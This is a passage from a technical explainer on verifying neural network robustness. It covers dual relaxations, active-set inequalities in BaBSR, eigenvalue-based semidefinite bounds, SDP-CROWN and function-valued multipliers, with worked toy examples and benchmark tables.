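where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the rest. There is one such inequality for every set I.

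Attaching multipliers to the combined equation x = ReLU(Wy + b) would avoid the long list. The resulting problem separates by layer, since each layer's activations occur only in the equation that produces them and the one that uses them. But each layer's problem is then NP-hard in general, as it was when one group contained a whole hidden layer. De Palma and colleagues reject this approach for a different reason, writing incorrectly that the problem doesn't separate by layer.

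Moving the inequalities into the objective with multipliers instead makes every term linear. The small problems are then even simpler than in the original method, because setting each activation and each switch to one of its limits solves them. The only difficulty left is the number of multipliers.

The solver starts with the triangles alone. After a fixed number of gradient steps, it finds the most violated inequality for each neuron at the current solution of the small problems, which takes one check per input, and gives it a multiplier. It then continues with the larger set and adds more at intervals. Leaving an inequality out can only loosen the bound, so the search can stop at any time. In the small network, two extra multipliers are enough. With a multiplier of 1 on both x₁ ≤ 1 + b and x₂ ≤ 1 − b, the objective becomes

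x₁ + x₂ + (1 + b − x₁) + (1 − b − x₂) = 2.

The cleanest test runs the same solver inside BaBSR with and without the extra inequalities, on the Base, Wide and Deep networks:

| | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, triangles only | 827 s | 534 s | 253 s |
| Average time, active set | 422 s | 170 s | 227 s |
| Cases per rule, triangles only | 68,582 | 35,877 | 9,347 |
| Cases per rule, active set | 9,472 | 1,873 | 2,302 |
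| Unsettled, triangles only | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Unsettled, active set | 7% | 3% | 2% |

Each case takes about four to six times as long with the active set, partly because every set I needs its own masked copy of the weights. The number of cases falls by a factor of 19 on Wide, which easily makes up for the extra time, but only by a factor of four on Deep, where almost no time is saved. Tighter bounds also have to be quick to compute. When De Palma and colleagues gave the same inequalities to Gurobi's mixed-integer solver, it failed to settle between 64% and 91% of the rules.

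### Quadratic constraints and eigenvalues

A ReLU with input z and output x satisfies x ≥ 0, x ≥ z and x(x − z) ≤ 0, and these three conditions force x = max(0, z). The bounds l ≤ y ≤ u on a variable y can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (y − l)(y − u) ≤ 0. Each of these constraints can have a multiplier.

In the small network, let the multipliers be 1 for x(x − z) ≤ 0 on both neurons, 1 for a² ≤ 1 and ½ for b² ≤ 1. Each neuron then maximises x + xz − x², which is at most (1 + z)²/4. The two values add up to ½(1 + a)² + ½b², and with the terms for the limits the total is

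½(1 + a)² + ½b² + (1 − a²) + ½(1 − b²) = 2 + a − ½a² ≤ 2.5.

This proves the 2.5 rule without any splitting, and the best multipliers give 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The result is tighter because z₁² + z₂² = 2(a² + b²) is at most 4, which shrinks the square of allowed pre-activations to a disc around the diamond that the network can reach.

In a deeper network, the products of x and z tie each layer to the one before, so the problem no longer splits. What remains is a single quadratic function of all N activations, c + gᵀx + ½xᵀHx, and finding its maximum over a box is NP-hard in general. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, bound it with an eigenvalue. They rescale every activation to lie between −1 and 1 and put a 1 in front of the vector x to get v. The quadratic part is then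 ½vᵀMv, where M contains g and H. Since the squared length of v is at most N + 1,

½vᵀMv ≤ ½(N + 1) × (the largest eigenvalue of M, or 0 if that is negative).

Adding a non-negative adjustment ωᵢ for each entry of v makes the search smoother. If the smallest eigenvalue of diag(ω) − M is −e, where e ≥ 0, the bound is c + ½Σ(ωᵢ + e). With the best multipliers, this bound equals the one from the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which optimises over matrices without negative eigenvalues.

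General solvers for that relaxation need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of activations, or about 10 petabytes for 10,000 activations. Dathathri and colleagues avoid storing the matrix M by using the Lanczos method, which estimates the eigenvector they need from products of M with vectors. Automatic differentiation computes each product in roughly the time of two forward and backward passes. A gradient step then updates the multipliers. Because the estimated eigenvalue could make the bound invalid, the final bound uses a full eigenvalue computation, which takes 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for an estimate.

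The results for 500 test images show how much the training matters:

| Network and largest pixel change | Accuracy under attack | Verified, linear program | Verified, eigenvalue method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for linear bounds, 0.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.1 | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.05 | 46.6% | 1.8% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional, 2/255 | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
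| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, 2/255 | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

Quadratic constraints add almost nothing if training has already made a network easy to verify with linear bounds. For other networks, they turn a nearly useless certificate into a fairly good one. But verifying a convolutional network can take up to three hours per image on a GPU, and the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grows from 13 percentage points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network to 31 on the larger one. Dathathri and colleagues report that this gap keeps growing with network size.

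The eigenvalue method can handle quadratic rules without relaxing them further. In a second test, the rule was that an image generator's squared reconstruction error must stay below a limit when its internal code changes. The method verified this for changes about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could.

### One multiplier for a whole layer

The eigenvalue involves every activation at once. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps some of the eigenvalue's advantage for inputs that form a Euclidean ball, and adds only one multiplier per layer. Bound propagation handles balls badly because it chooses each neuron's lines from an interval, and the intervals together describe the box around the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

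Suppose a layer's pre-activations lie within a distance ρ of a centre ẑ, and the verifier wants an upper bound on wᵀReLU(z) with slopes g. Pricing the constraint ‖z − ẑ‖² ≤ ρ² at τ/2 gives each neuron the problem

maximise w·ReLU(z) − gz − (τ/2)(z − ẑ)².

A squared distance is a sum over neurons, so the neurons stay separate, and on each side of 0 the curve is a parabola with a simple maximum. The result, restated as an upper bound, is

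wᵀReLU(z) ≤ gᵀz + ½[τ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/τ],

with φᵢ = max(wᵢ − gᵢ + τẑᵢ, gᵢ − τẑᵢ, 0). Chiu and colleagues derive it from a semidefinite relaxation.

Suppose the inputs of the small network fill the disc a² + b² ≤ 1, so that the pre-activations fill a disc of radius √2. The true maximum is still 2. With slopes of ½, the triangles give x₁ + x₂ ≤ a + √2, which is at most 2.41. The new formula with τ = ½ gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ a + 1, which is at most 2, so the bound on the maximum is exact. The constant term is smaller by a factor of √2. This equals √n for two neurons, the largest improvement that Chiu and colleagues prove.

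On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of the images in 73 seconds each, while α-CROWN verified 2.5% and Beta-CROWN 5%. Those two baselines are weak when the allowed inputs don't form a box, as in this test. Multiplying together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch distances verified 47.5% in almost no time, and SDP-CROWN's 16-point lead over that calculation is a fairer measure of its benefit than its lead over the baselines. SDP-CROWN has no comparable advantage when the allowed inputs do form a box, as they usually do in the other experiments.

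### Multipliers that are functions

The term μᵀ(z − Wx − b) compares a linear function of z with the same function of Wx + b. Any other function f can replace the linear one, because z equals Wx + b in every real run, so f(Wx + b) − f(z) is 0. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) uses this freedom in a framework for verifying probabilistic rules.

Write Fₗ for the whole step from the values xˡ to the values xˡ⁺¹, and choose a function fₗ for each layer, with the objective as the last one. Collecting terms as before gives the bound

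the maximum over x⁰ of f₁(F₀(x⁰))

+ Σ, for l = 1, …, L − 1, of the maximum over xˡ of fₗ₊₁(Fₗ(xˡ)) − fₗ(xˡ).

The verification problem still splits by layer for any choice of functions. The choice determines whether each layer's problem also splits by neuron, and how hard the resulting problems are.

In the small network, take f(z) = ½(z₁ + z₂) + ¼(z₁² + z₂²). The input problem is to maximise a + ½(a² + b²), which gives 2. Each neuron's problem is to maximise ReLU(z) − ½z − ¼z² = ½|z| − ¼z², which gives ¼. Adding the input problem and the two neuron problems gives a bound of 2.5, whereas linear functions could not give a bound below 3. Replacing ¼ in f with the best coefficient gives 1 + √2, the same bound as with quadratic constraints. If f is the function that the rest of the network computes, here ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), the neuron problems contribute 0 and the bound is exact, but the input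 problem is then the original verification problem.

Functions are especially useful when the network is random, for example because it adds noise or draws its weights from a distribution. A rule may then concern an average, such as a classifier's average confidence on images unlike its training data. The verifier compares f(z) with the expected value of f given the previous layer. If f is linear, this expected value depends on the noise only through the noise's mean.

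For instance, suppose z is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the rule concerns the average of ReLU(z), which is ¼. With a linear function, the best upper bound is ½, because the verifier uses only the mean of z, which is 0, and its limits. With f(z) = ½z + kz², the expected value of f(z) is k/3, since the variance of z is ⅓. The bound is then k/3 plus the maximum of ½|z| − kz² over the interval. The best k is about 0.43, which lowers the bound to 0.289.

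*Make Sure You're Unsure* reports significant improvements over existing methods even with simple functions that keep the optimisation efficient, and leaves the search for better ones to future work. The method's guarantees still depend heavily on the intermediate bounds. It also requires the random values to stay within a finite range, so it can't handle ordinary Gaussian noise without some change, such as cutting off the tails.
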